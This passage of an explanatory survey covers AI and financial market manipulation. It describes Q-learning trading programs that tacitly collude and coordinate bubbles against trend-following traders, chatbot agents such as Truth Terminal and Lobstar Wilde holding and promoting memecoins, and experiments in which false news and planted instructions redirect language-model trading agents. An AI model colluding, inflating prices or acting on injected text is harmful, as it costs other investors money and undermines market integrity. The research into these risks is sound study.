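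Critics have questioned whether the noisy-market result should be called collusion. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) calls the behaviour "pseudo-collusive". *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) reports that researchers disagree about whether algorithmic collusion arises naturally. It cites work that attributes seemingly collusive profits to unsophisticated programs that explore too little.

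Dou and colleagues concede that over-pruning might not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense. They reply that it meets their own definition, because the programs earn more than competitors would and each could make a short-term gain at the other's expense. It also affects the market in much the same way as a deliberate cartel. On exploration, they argue that earlier studies mostly restricted what the programs could learn, whereas over-pruning is a general feature of reinforcement learning.

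The reply is stronger on the first point than on the second. People who trade at a distorted price lose the same amount whatever caused the distortion. But a firm can try to correct a learning error. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) found that a related kind of collusion disappears in a model of auctions if the designer gives the programs enough feedback. A trading firm could similarly estimate what its program would have earned from orders it did not place. The firm would need a good estimate of price impact to do this, and in the experiment by Tsaknaki and colleagues, a trader with the correct formula lost heavily after estimating it from too little data.

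The two mechanisms also need different remedies. Removing the programs' memory of the last price ended collusion in the quiet market. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting memory or complexity could worsen over-pruning in other markets, because simpler programs may learn less accurately.

### Effects on prices and liquidity

Prices are useful partly because they reveal what informed traders know, and they reveal less when those traders hold back. In the example with a true value of 2, each trader orders about 146 units when profits are three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel's. The price then rises to 1.58 instead of 1.67, a quarter further from the true value than under competition. Dou and colleagues measure the information in prices by dividing the variance of the informed orders by the variance of the noise orders. In the example, this ratio is about 23 per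 cent lower than under competition.

They also report lower liquidity, in the narrow sense that the market maker's own holdings change more when noise traders trade. In the main experiments, the information-insensitive investors determine almost all of the price impact, which stays at about 0.002 per unit whether or not the programs collude. A noise trader's order would therefore move the price about as far in either case.

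The average gains and losses per period depended on how much noise trading there was and on how strongly the information-insensitive investors responded to the price:

| Units these investors buy per 1.00 fall in price | Typical size of noise orders | Each program | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 500 | 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
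| 500 | 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| 5 | 2 | +0.54 | about 0 | −1.08 |

Most of these losses would occur without collusion, because informed traders profit from uninformed ones even when they compete. In the first row, two competing speculators would have earned about 98 together. Collusion raised that to about 108, so it cost the other investors about 10 more.

A steady loss of this size hurts the people who bear it, but it isn't a financial crisis. Dou (2025) suggests in a set of slides that it might contribute to one, because traders may find it harder to borrow when liquidity falls, and that can destabilize a market. Dou relies on other studies for this argument about borrowing. Nobody borrows in the simulated market, so it cannot produce a fire sale.

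### Programs that plan a bubble

The programs in these experiments trade a different asset in each period, so they cannot buy now to sell later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), also by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, removes this restriction. Informed speculators again trade on what they know, but they now share the market with feedback traders, who follow trends. Arbitrageurs also bet against mispriced assets, but constraints limit how much they can bet, and they cannot correct mispricing by themselves.

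The programs also have a planning module, which predicts how a trade now will change the situations they face later. Goldstein calls this method "coupled Q-learning" and ordinary Q-learning "reactive". Ordinary Q-learning also takes the future into account, through the term ρ × max Q(s′, x′), but a program first has to find a profitable sequence of trades by chance. The value of the last step is then passed back through the table one entry at a time. According to Goldstein, only the planning programs learned to coordinate on a whole price path.

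A simplified example shows how such a path makes money. Suppose good news raises a share's true value from 100 to 104, and the price rises by 1 for every 100 shares bought and falls by 1 for every 100 sold.

1. Two programs buy 300 shares each, and the price rises from 100 to 106. They pay 103 a share on average.
2. Feedback traders see the rise and buy 400 shares, which takes the price to 110.
3. The programs sell all 600 shares, at 107 on average, and the price falls back to 104.

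The programs make 2,400 between them. The feedback traders paid an average of 108 for shares worth 104, so they lose 1,600. The other 800 comes from traders who traded with the programs and the feedback traders at the moving price. The news was real, and the programs only exaggerated its effect, without spreading rumours or placing fake orders. They can do the same with bad news by selling together, waiting for feedback traders to follow, and buying back.

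Dou and colleagues identify two obstacles to such a scheme. The first is time inconsistency, which means that the traders would later gain by breaking a plan they chose at the start. When the price reaches 110, each program would make more by selling before the other. The one that sells first gets an average of 108.5 a share and makes 1,650, while the slower one gets 105.5 and makes 750. Under the original plan, each would make 1,200. A trader that expects the other to sell early has a reason to sell even earlier, so the bubble may never form.

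The other obstacle is weak punishment. In the earlier experiments, a program that stopped colluding faced a period of intense competition that wiped out its extra profit. This threat is missing at the start of a bubble. If one program doesn't buy its share, the price doesn't rise enough to attract many feedback traders, so profits stay small and the other program has little to take away.

The trained programs overcame both obstacles with what Dou and colleagues call compounded price-trigger rules. Goldstein describes the mechanism as similar to the simpler price-trigger strategies, but more elaborate because the behaviour is more complex. Presumably each program keeps to its part as long as the price follows the expected path, and departures at one stage affect later ones. As before, the programs could not communicate.

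The programs settled on creating bubbles when feedback trading was strong. This makes sense, since they profit at the feedback traders' expense. In the example, if the feedback traders had bought 100 shares at step 2 instead of 400, the price would have peaked at 107 and the programs would have sold at 104 on average, for a total profit of 600. Goldstein reports that the strategy makes prices more volatile and more fragile, but gives no figures for how far prices overshoot or how much the feedback traders lose. The result shows that learning programs can coordinate on a bubble, but not whether a real one would be large enough to matter.

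The outcome also depends on who the other traders are. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve paper, describes classic herding experiments repeated with language models in place of people. The models relied mainly on their own information and followed the crowd less than people do, although instructing them to pursue profit could make them herd. If investors took advice from such models, there might be fewer feedback traders to exploit.

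### From the simulation to a real exchange

Goldstein argues that results like these are "quite credible" as a guide to real markets. Researchers who experiment on people worry about external validity, or whether their subjects would behave the same way outside the laboratory. Goldstein thinks this worry is unlikely to arise with AI agents, because they do not distinguish between an experiment and a real market. In the slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) says more mildly that such experiments are "less subject to" the problem.

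The argument rightly rules out one source of error, since a Q-learning program does not behave differently when it is observed. But a laboratory market can also differ from a real one, and a program's behavior depends on the market it learned in. Mizuta's program, for instance, learned to pump up a share's price only when the simulated market responded to its trades. The original study of collusion makes a smaller claim than Goldstein does, describing itself as a proof of concept and calling for models based on real data and for programs that use deep learning.

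One difference from real exchanges is training time. If each period lasted a second, the shortest runs would take more than three years of trading and the longest more than 8,000. If each period lasted a millisecond, the shortest would fit into one trading day and the longest would take about eight and a half years. The traders, the rules and the distribution of values also stay the same throughout, which would not happen on a real exchange.

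Dou and colleagues answer that firms do not need to train their programs on an exchange. Hedge funds often train them in simulated markets first, much as makers of self-driving cars do. That solves the problem of time, but the programs that collude in the experiments have learned together in the same market from the beginning. Competing firms would train their programs separately, and each program would trade against its real rivals only afterwards. Price-trigger strategies might then fail, because one program's threshold for aggressive trading need not match another's. Over-pruning should survive better, since a program that has learned to trade cautiously in its own simulator will keep doing so in other markets.

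The programs are also unusually alike. They use the same method, usually with the same settings, and have the same information about the asset. Real speculators have different information, so a strong price move might mean that a rival was greedy or knew something. Dou and colleagues tried programs with different forgetting rates, and report that their results hold across reasonable settings. Other research suggests that the tables are not essential. According to *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents*, Cont and Xiong found in 2024 that market makers trained with deep reinforcement learning kept the gap between their buying and selling prices above the competitive level. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) studies programs that carry out large orders,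 and links their extra profits to memory.

Similarity among the programs could be realistic in one respect. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* points out that when many traders run the same underlying model, they may share its errors. Firms that bought the same trading software could all trade too cautiously.

Noise is a more serious problem for the price-trigger result. That mechanism dominated only when the typical noise order was below about 3 per cent of a speculator's typical order, and few real markets can have so little uninformed trading. Over-pruning became dominant when noise orders reached nearly a fifth of the size of a speculator's, a more plausible level. So if real speculators do collude tacitly in either way, it is more likely to result from the shared caution that over-pruning produces than from price-trigger punishment.

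Real market makers also try hard to work out what informed traders know. Dou and colleagues say that over-pruning produces collusion in markets like this too, and prove that such an outcome can exist in theory. The simulations support this claim less well than Dou and colleagues suggest. To represent a market where information drives prices, they reduced the responsiveness of the information-insensitive investors from 500 to 5. Under their pricing formula, the market maker then gives its estimate of the true value a weight of only 0.4 per cent. The speculators' orders also become about a hundred times smaller while the amount of noise stays the same, so the experiment may just simulate another noisy market.

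Finally, no new traders can enter the simulation. If two programs are earning too much because both trade too cautiously, another firm could trade more aggressively without being punished. In the earlier example, where each program buys 146 units, a program that switched to 177 would earn about 3 per cent more. A Q-learning program could easily miss such a small gain, but a firm with analysts and millions of past trades to study would probably find it. Extra competitors would also erode the profits. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion* notes that most studies of collusion between trading programs use fewer than ten programs, and often only two to four. It also discusses an earlier model in which five competitors were enough to restore competitive prices. Collusion could still occur in markets that a handful of firms dominate. Human dealers may have colluded in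 such a market, since Dou and colleagues cite research from the 1990s on whether Nasdaq's market makers did so tacitly by avoiding certain prices.

Market data cannot yet show whether trading programs learn to collude in real markets. Goldstein says researchers do not know which traders use which algorithms, so they cannot compare markets with and without learning programs. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reported in an article on an early draft of the paper that Wall Street had so far avoided a scandal over AI-powered abuses. But programs that collude without messages or agreements would leave little of the evidence that usually starts such scandals. The lack of messages or agreements also makes this collusion difficult to deal with under the law.

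## Posts that moved prices, from a hacked news account to the chatbot Truth Terminal

The programs in the simulations moved prices by trading, but posts have also moved prices in real markets. Three such incidents affected American shares. In another, a chatbot called Truth Terminal praised a joke cryptocurrency and within days held some of it. This is the closest case so far to a language-model agent promoting its own investment.

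### Two false reports of explosions

At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Almost every American market fell within three minutes, according to Reuters' *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies dropped 143 points, or about 1 per cent. KQED cites an estimate that the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, lost $136.5 billion in value.

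The agency announced the hack at 1:12. Oil prices and the yield on ten-year American government bonds had also dipped briefly, the Associated Press (2013) itself reported. Shares recovered within minutes, and by 1:45 the Dow was about 1 per cent above the previous day's close, according to Memmott (2013).

The hackers did not need AI to write a one-sentence tweet. The speed of the fall suggests that trading programs that scan headlines may have started the selling, but a person can also read a tweet and sell within three minutes. Researchers have since tested in simulated markets how language-model agents respond to false news. It is also unclear whether the hackers wanted to make money. A group supporting the Syrian president claimed the attack, and the news reports mention no trades by its members. If they had bet on a fall beforehand, the attack would have been a textbook case of manipulation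 by information.

On 22 May 2023 a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) reported that the S&P 500 fell about 0.3 per cent shortly after 10 a.m., and called the photograph possibly the first AI-generated image to move the market. The dip lasted ten minutes, according to AFP's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023). Local authorities denied the report within 20 minutes, according to PolitiFact.

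A machine probably made this forgery, and people with large followings spread it. Its effect on prices is less certain. Snopes says only that the picture "may have" caused the dip, and notes that the market fell 0.26 per cent in the four minutes after one prominent user shared it. Shares often move that much in a morning for no obvious reason. A fall of 1 per cent across several markets at once, as in 2013, is much harder to explain as coincidence.

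Even if the photograph caused the whole dip, it moved the market only about a third as far as the single sentence hackers posted from a trusted news agency's account in 2013. Image generators have made forgeries easy to produce, but a manipulator also needs people to believe them, and the hackers used an account that people already trusted. Both lies were easy to check, since anyone in Washington could look at the building. People who sold during those minutes lost money to whoever bought from them, but prices probably recovered too fast for a fire sale to start.

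### An essay with nothing to debunk

The fall in share prices in February 2026 lasted longer, and the text that preceded it was not a lie. On Sunday 22 February, the small firm Citrini Research and its co-author Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes it as highly speculative financial fiction. It is written as a memo from June 2028, after AI agents have replaced many office workers and consumer spending has collapsed. The next day the Dow lost more than 800 points, between 1 and 2 per cent, and closed at its low for the day. Only 27 per cent of stocks rose, according to DePorre (2026). IBM fell 13 per cent and several software companies fell more than 9 per cent, as Small (2026) reported in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*.

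It is hard to say how much of this the essay caused. TheStreet Pro points out that investors also had bad news about tariffs that day. The Daily Perspective's *A Substack Post Spooked Wall Street. That Should Worry All of Us* (2026) attributes IBM's fall partly to Anthropic's announcement that its software could speed up the modernization of programs in COBOL, an old programming language that many of IBM's customers still use. That article is credited to an AI persona, so it is worth treating with care. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says only that the dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

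The essay was about AI, but AI played no known part in spreading it. The essay also stated clearly that it was not a prediction, so it doesn't count as manipulation. But this also meant that nobody could end the episode with a correction. Citadel Securities, a large market maker, published a rebuttal within days, citing rising demand for software engineers among other things, but this was an argument about the future, which investors could weigh and still sell. By the end of the week they were also worrying about inflation, private lending and the Middle East, so there is no clear moment at which the essay's effect wore off.

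This is a worrying precedent for AI-written posts. A model that writes persuasive, clearly labelled speculation could affect prices for longer than one that posts false reports of explosions, and a rule against false statements would not stop the speculation.

### How a chatbot came to own a token

Truth Terminal's posts were mostly jokes, and they too contained little that anyone could check. The chatbot came out of an experiment in which Andy Ayrey set two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus talking to each other endlessly on a website. DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* recounts that the two copies produced a mock religion around "goatse", an obscene picture from the early internet. Ayrey wrote a paper about it and gave this material to Truth Terminal, which he had based on Meta's Llama model. Truth Terminal then began posting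 about goatse on X, formerly Twitter.

In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began talking with Truth Terminal and sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, which he called a research grant with no strings attached. Its posts at the time already mentioned a plan to launch a token, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. Truth Terminal never launched one, but on 10 October someone who has remained anonymous created Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on pump.fun, a website where anyone can issue a token. GOAT is a memecoin, a token based on an internet joke, whose value comes from the attention the joke gets.

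Ayrey told the chatbot that its followers had made a goatse coin, and it fully endorsed the coin, Unchained reported. On 12 October the chatbot's wallet received a gift of more than 1.9 million GOAT. Judging by prices reported that week, this was about 0.2 per cent of all GOAT in existence.

The price took off on Tuesday 15 October after an X user known for alarming stories about AI wrote that Andreessen had sent $50,000 to help an AI agent "escape into the wild", and that it had now "spawned" a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. The token's value doubled by the end of the day, while other users spread the story that the chatbot had created its own coin. Ayrey replied that the chatbot "didn't actually make it", but GOAT's page on pump.fun encouraged the same mistake by describing the coin as Truth Terminal's creation. A post by Truth Terminal was not the immediate cause of the rise, and it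 was people who created the false impression about the coin's origin.

Some later accounts give the software too much credit. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) states that Truth Terminal raised the value of its wallet to over $1 million through promotion. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) gives more credit to the memecoin community, which seized on the coin and the story behind it. The second account fits the dates better. Truth Terminal's posts supplied the joke the coin was named after and an endorsement to pass around, but pump.fun's users were already looking for something to bet on and would have found another joke without them.

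### Who held the wallet and who chose the posts

Ayrey controlled the money. He confirmed that he had created the bitcoin wallet, and DL News reports that he appears to have also created the one that received GOAT. IQ.wiki, an online encyclopedia and a weak source, quotes Ayrey as saying that he manages the wallet and will not touch its holdings until he has set up a transparent way to make decisions about them. It also says the chatbot could only produce text and memes and could not trade. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that Ayrey later sold Truth Terminal's holding of another memecoin, Fartcoin, to a private buyer.

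Ayrey's control over the posts is less clear, because he has described it in different ways. In July 2024 he said the chatbot wrote the tweets but he filtered them before they went out. In October he said he monitored the account in case he had to stop a racist post, and that he had deleted only two. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with Agnew, he said he selected among branches of the model's output and steered it towards whatever was new. In all of these accounts, a person could block a post or choose a different one.

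Ayrey also had a financial interest. According to the encyclopedia, he disclosed holding 1.25 million GOAT, which he said were gifts he had not traded. At the token's peak, his holding would have been worth about $1.6 million on paper, and the chatbot's 1.9 million tokens about $2.5 million.

None of this amounts to a pump-and-dump. There was no purchase before the endorsement, the wallet had not sold any GOAT by the time of Unchained's report, and its address was public, so buyers could see what it held. The posts made no false claim about the coin's prospects. The law on such tokens varies by country, but there is no good evidence that either the chatbot or Ayrey set out to cheat anyone.

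The gifts are more worrying, because someone who issues a token can send 1 per cent of it to a popular chatbot, keep the rest, and sell if the chatbot mentions it. This can work even if the chatbot has no plan or wish for profit, as long as it has an audience and tends to reply to whatever people send it. The blog amistrongeryet, which argues that the episode reveals more about crypto than about AI, quotes an observer who noticed that people kept sending Truth Terminal new memecoins in the hope that it would promote them. According to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*, another token had overtaken GOAT by late October 2024.

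### The rise and fall of GOAT

DL News and two reports by Fortune give the total value of all GOAT at several dates:

| Date in 2024 | Value of all GOAT |
|---|---|
| 10 October | Launch |
| 17 October | $278 million |
| 24 October | $722 million |
| November | $1.3 billion (peak) |
| 19 December | $510 million |

In October, Fortune (2024) reported that the craze for GOAT had set off a wave of imitations and pushed the number of daily users of Solana, the blockchain on which GOAT trades, to a record of almost 9 million. The price of Solana's own coin also rose. By December, Fortune (2024) was describing GOAT as old news.

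The decline continued. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) studied the tokens of eleven AI-branded projects on Solana, including Truth Terminal, and found that they had fallen 88 to 99 per cent from their peaks. An 88 per cent fall, the smallest in that range, would leave GOAT with a total value of about $160 million.

Yu and colleagues also estimated that, of 287,946 wallets that had held GOAT, 36 per cent were in profit and 54 per cent were at a loss in the latest data, from the end of February 2026. The median result was a loss of one cent, so many wallets had only ever held trivial amounts. The top 1 per cent of the profitable wallets took 78 per cent of the profits. Together, the wallets were $24 million ahead, but since trading mostly passes money from one holder to another, that surplus is probably the paper value of tokens that nobody has sold yet. These figures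 are rough because the researchers inferred trades from daily balances and could not tell gifts from purchases.

Tens of thousands of people lost money on GOAT, but their losses had no meaningful effect on the economy. At its peak, GOAT's total value was less than 1 per cent of what the false tweet of 2013 erased from the S&P 500 for a few minutes. People mostly bought it as a gamble, and no bank or pension fund is known to have depended on it.

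### Why small tokens are easy to move

Many small tokens trade without an order book. Buyers and sellers trade with a pool, a program that holds both the token and a better-known cryptocurrency (the "coins" in the example below) and sets the price by a formula. In a constant-product pool, the number of coins multiplied by the number of tokens must stay the same after every trade, apart from a small fee. Tokens launched through Virtuals, the largest platform for AI-agent tokens, move to such pools once they reach a certain size.

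Suppose a pool holds 1,000 coins and 1,000,000 tokens, and the product of the two must stay at 1 billion. If a buyer adds 100 coins, the pool has 1,100 coins and can keep only 1 billion ÷ 1,100 = 909,091 tokens, so the buyer receives the other 90,909. The price is the ratio of coins to tokens, so it rises from 1 coin per thousand tokens to 1.21, an increase of 21 per cent.

A purchase that increases the pool's coins by a fraction f multiplies the token's price by (1 + f)². If the pool had held ten times as many coins and tokens, the same purchase would have raised the price by only 2 per cent.

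If the buyer sells straight away, the formula runs backwards and returns exactly 100 coins, minus fees. A promoter therefore needs other people to buy as well. In this example the promoter buys first and then posts about the token, and followers put in 200 coins:

| Step | Coins in the pool | Tokens in the pool | Coins per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.00 |
| Promoter buys 90,909 tokens for 100 coins | 1,100 | 909,091 | 1.21 |
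| Followers buy 139,860 tokens for 200 coins | 1,300 | 769,231 | 1.69 |
| Promoter sells 90,909 tokens for 137.4 coins | 1,162.6 | 860,140 | 1.35 |
| Followers sell 139,860 tokens for 162.6 coins | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.00 |

The promoter makes 37.4 coins and the followers lose the same amount. An agent that got its tokens as a gift is in a better position than the promoter, because it paid nothing for them and gains from any sale.

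The example also shows how a token can quickly reach a huge total value. Suppose that 10 million tokens exist, most of them outside the pool. At the starting price they are worth 10,000 coins. The promoter's purchase of 100 coins raises their total value to 12,100 coins, an increase of 21 coins for each coin spent. The holders can't all take that value out. Someone who sold 1 million tokens, nominally worth 1,000 coins, to the pool at the start would receive only 500. Total value is therefore a poor guide to how much money people have put into a token and how much they could lose.

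### Agents with wallets in 2025 and 2026

Several later agents had both an audience and a token. The best documented is Lobstar Wilde, which had more control over its money than Truth Terminal did. On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, gave it an X account, a wallet containing $50,000 in cryptocurrency, and the task of turning the money into $1 million, according to ForkLog. SolanaFloor reports that strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR, assigned 5 per cent of it to the bot's wallet and arranged for the wallet to collect fees on every trade. The bot therefore stood to gain from anything that drew attention to the token. Pash had shaped its personality and desires instead of telling it what not to do.

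Lobstar Wilde's next actions were not manipulation. It posted parables, insulted people who asked it for help, and sent them small amounts of LOBSTAR. On 22 February a user asked for a few hundred dollars' worth of cryptocurrency to treat an uncle's tetanus, which he said a lobster had caused. The bot sent him its entire stake of about 52 million tokens, nominally worth about $442,000, probably because of an error with decimals or the interface. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) found that the recipient had sold some of the tokens for about $40,000.

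The blunder was good publicity for the token. Whale Alert reported that the price later rose by about 32 per cent, and Le (2026), in *AI Trading Agent Accidentally Sends Entire $441,780 Memecoin Stack to X User*, reported a surge of 190 per cent. The agent had a motive to raise the price, and its mistake did raise it, but the agent could not profit because it had given away all its tokens.

Many of the other supposed agents may not have been agents. Yu and colleagues examined ten projects and found that only three traded with pooled money. AIXBT, which did not, published trading suggestions on social media while having its own token with more than 420,000 holders, a clear conflict of interest. The largest, ai16z, did trade. Its token reached a total value of $2.7 billion in January 2025, although the fund behind it never held more than $23 million. Because ai16z tokens were among the fund's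 main holdings, talk that raised the token's price also made the fund look more successful.

Across all eleven projects on Solana, about 925,000 wallets had lost a combined $192 million by the end of February 2026. Yu and colleagues compare the pattern to a pump-and-dump, but they blame hype about AI and found no organized scheme. Two of the three researchers work for Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm, so they had little reason to make the sector look bad. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) examined 13 agent projects with tokens and reports that Virtuals accounted for about 90 per cent of their combined value, and that most tokens for individual applications were worth less than $1 million each. The price of a token that small is easy to move without attracting much attention.

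Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, looked like a place where large numbers of agents might start promoting tokens to one another. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined its first nine days and found signs of coordination, such as shared naming patterns or duplicate posts, in 13.7 per cent of the 27,269 agents. In the largest operation, 136 accounts made 2,411 posts with the same instruction to create CLAW tokens.

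The token messages on Moltbook look more like the work of a few people running many accounts than of agents conspiring. Activity on the site rose and fell with the working day in America and Europe, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write settings files that tell their agents what to believe and how to post. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), only 3.6 per cent of agents both created tokens and took part in discussions, so the token messages were probably not persuading many of the agents in those discussions to buy.

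The one large price move connected with Moltbook came from people's excitement about the site. According to DL News' *What is Moltbook?*, a token called MOLT reached a total value of $93 million and then fell 75 per cent within days. The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral* could not establish that the token had any official link to the site.

The tools for a more serious case are now easy to combine. Daodu (2026), in *Coinbase Now Lets AI Agents Trade in Your Crypto Account*, reports that customers of the exchange can let ChatGPT, Claude or Grok place real trades. An owner could give the same agent a social media account in an afternoon. There is still no well-documented case of an agent that decided for itself to buy a token, promote it and sell, and such a case would be difficult to prove even if it had happened. Yu and colleagues could follow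 every transaction from the wallets that projects had made public, but they could not tell whether a program or a person had initiated it.

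## Experiments with language-model agents that read news, post and trade

Outsiders can rarely see what a real agent read before it traded. Researchers have therefore built simulated markets in which they choose what language-model agents read and record what the agents do. Most of these experiments test how agents respond to false news. In a few, agents spread false news themselves, usually because the researchers told them to.

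### False news and a single agent

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested what an attacker could do to a trading agent just by posting in public. Their main agent calls GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, once per decision. The model receives a share's recent prices, technical indicators, the account's position and a selection of news, and returns an order to buy, sell or hold. Wang and Saxena recorded its decisions on 15 American shares, then added one false item to the news and ran it again. They counted an attack as successful if the order changed in direction or size. When they repeated the query 150 times without a false item, the order never changed.

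False news changed 62 per cent of decisions, while planted instructions, which are meant to make the model disregard its orders, changed only 14 per cent. A quarter of those instructions called for misusing tools that this agent didn't have, and without them the figure is 16 per cent. False news was more effective because it looks like the material the model is supposed to trade on, whereas a message telling the model to abandon its strategy conflicts with its instructions. Most security tests of language models measure resistance to planted instructions, so a good score is little evidence of how a model will handle false news.

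Concrete false reports worked best, changing 79 per cent of decisions, while vague claims about investors' mood changed 51 per cent. Two short reports about company executives changed the decision on all 15 shares every time. In a smaller test, such a report still worked when Wang and Saxena surrounded it with 240 other headlines. The agent checked whether a report concerned the right company, and false news about a different one changed only 7 per cent of decisions.

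The effect of fake technical indicators depended on what the agent had been about to do. They changed 91 per cent of decisions when it had been about to do nothing, but 12 per cent when it had been about to buy, probably because its data also included real indicators that supported buying. Removing either sign of credibility, the named source or the urgent wording, from a report that had always worked made it fail every time, although the claim stayed the same. This suggests that a report's influence on the model depends largely on its style, but Wang and Saxena tried each report on only one share, five times per wording.

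Larger models were only partly better at resisting manipulation. Five of the strongest attacks succeeded 65 per cent of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44 per cent against the larger GPT-4o and 45 per cent against GPT-5, which reasons before it answers. GPT-4o could reject fake indicators that contradicted the real ones, but nothing in its data contradicted a false report of an event. Most of these tests labelled the false item as adversarial, which probably made the agents look safer than they were. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item, but changed its decision in 46 per cent of trials when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. All of these models are older or cheaper than the best available in late 2026. Wang and Saxena chose mainly cheap, fast models because a retail investor would probably use them.

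An attacker could usually choose the direction of the trade as well. In tests with false reports of particular events, 87 per cent of the changed decisions went in the intended direction. In a separate test, each successful attack committed about $16,000 of an account's $20,000 in buying power. But a single false report barely affected the account's final balance, and the attacker gained nothing without also trading. The experiment replayed historical prices, so the agent's orders could not move them.

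### False news and a team of agents

Many designs divide the work among several agents, with analysts, for example, reporting to a coordinator that decides what to trade. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined how a false signal passes through such a team. One analyst read social media, another news, and a third company accounts. The researchers replayed the market for Apple's shares in November 2021 and replaced between 15 and 75 per cent of the posts that the social media analyst read.

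Posts with a random mixture of good and bad opinions did little harm. Relentlessly negative posts made the social media analyst much more pessimistic, and the coordinator's forecast moved about half as far, because the other two analysts still had accurate information. The table shows how much the negative posts changed the month's return, in percentage points:

| Design of the team | 15% false posts | 45% | 75% |
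|---|---|---|---|
| One agent reads everything | −5.2 | −5.7 | −5.4 |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −0.6 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| Three analysts, two coordinators who confer | −0.3 | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| One coordinator argues for buying, one for selling, a third decides | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Three coordinators compare different pairs of analysts, a fourth decides | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |

The single agent did worst, and the ranking was similar when Sua and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with a small Chinese model. However, the test covered only one stock over one month. In a long decline, false pessimism might have saved the team money.

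Adding agents does not always protect against false news. Wang and Saxena gave the same false news to a single agent and to teams organised in different ways. It changed 75 per cent of the single agent's decisions and 74 per cent of those made by a team whose analysts debated before a trader decided. The debate turned one false report into an apparent consensus. When three analysts instead reported separately to an agent that combined their views, the false news changed 9 per cent of decisions. The claim still appeared in at least one agent's report in every run, but the final trader received it as one doubtful item among several and usually didn't act on it. Such checks take time, which is a disadvantage for anyone trying to trade on news before others do.

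### When many agents make the same mistake

One deceived agent mostly harms its owner, so the danger to a market depends on how many agents make the same mistake at the same time. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similar language models' errors are. They gave seven models 64 trading situations and removed the part of each decision that could be explained by a gap between the share's price and its true value. The remaining part was more similar between more capable models, whether or not the same company had made them.

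Similarity matters because independent errors cancel out. If N agents each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Only the first part shrinks as more agents join. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second part at 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. With 100 agents, the variance would be about 0.0002 if they were independent, but with this correlation it is about 0.010, roughly 50 times as large. It would still be about 0.010 with a million agents.

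In one simulated market, a share's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language-model agents received a fairly accurate estimate of this value, so their shared judgement kept the price closer to the true value when they replaced traders who bought and sold at random. In a market consisting only of agents, the price was off by about 1.3 to 2.1 on average, depending on the model.

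Ross and colleagues then gave every agent the same false commentary in every round, claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In markets made up only of agents, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with only random traders. Orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, pushed the price towards the true value only 42 per cent of the time.

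This is good evidence that shared false information can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but weaker evidence that better models make markets riskier. The commentary included an instruction for every agent to trade on the lower estimate, so even dissimilar models would have erred in the same direction if they believed it. Each set-up also had only three runs.

Markets of language models can also misprice assets without false news. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in an experiment that economists first ran with people. Six participants repeatedly forecast the price of an asset that pays 3 per period, while cash earns 5 per cent. Each period's price is calculated by adding 3 to the average forecast for the next period and dividing the total by 1.05. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, the asset's true value. If everyone forecasts 100,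 the price is about 98, so even an unjustified forecast nearly comes true.

Some models kept the price near 60, while others produced bubbles in which it stayed above 300 for at least three periods. In markets with a mixture of models, the same set-up could end in calm or in repeated bubbles. Some advanced models that kept prices steady with others of the same kind began to follow trends when other models did, which could increase their profits but made prices more volatile. Unlike the Q-learning programs that learned to plan bubbles together, these models had no prior training in the market. However, they only made forecasts, and an experiment with six forecasters can't show how large a real bubble might become.

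### One headline and several hundred agents

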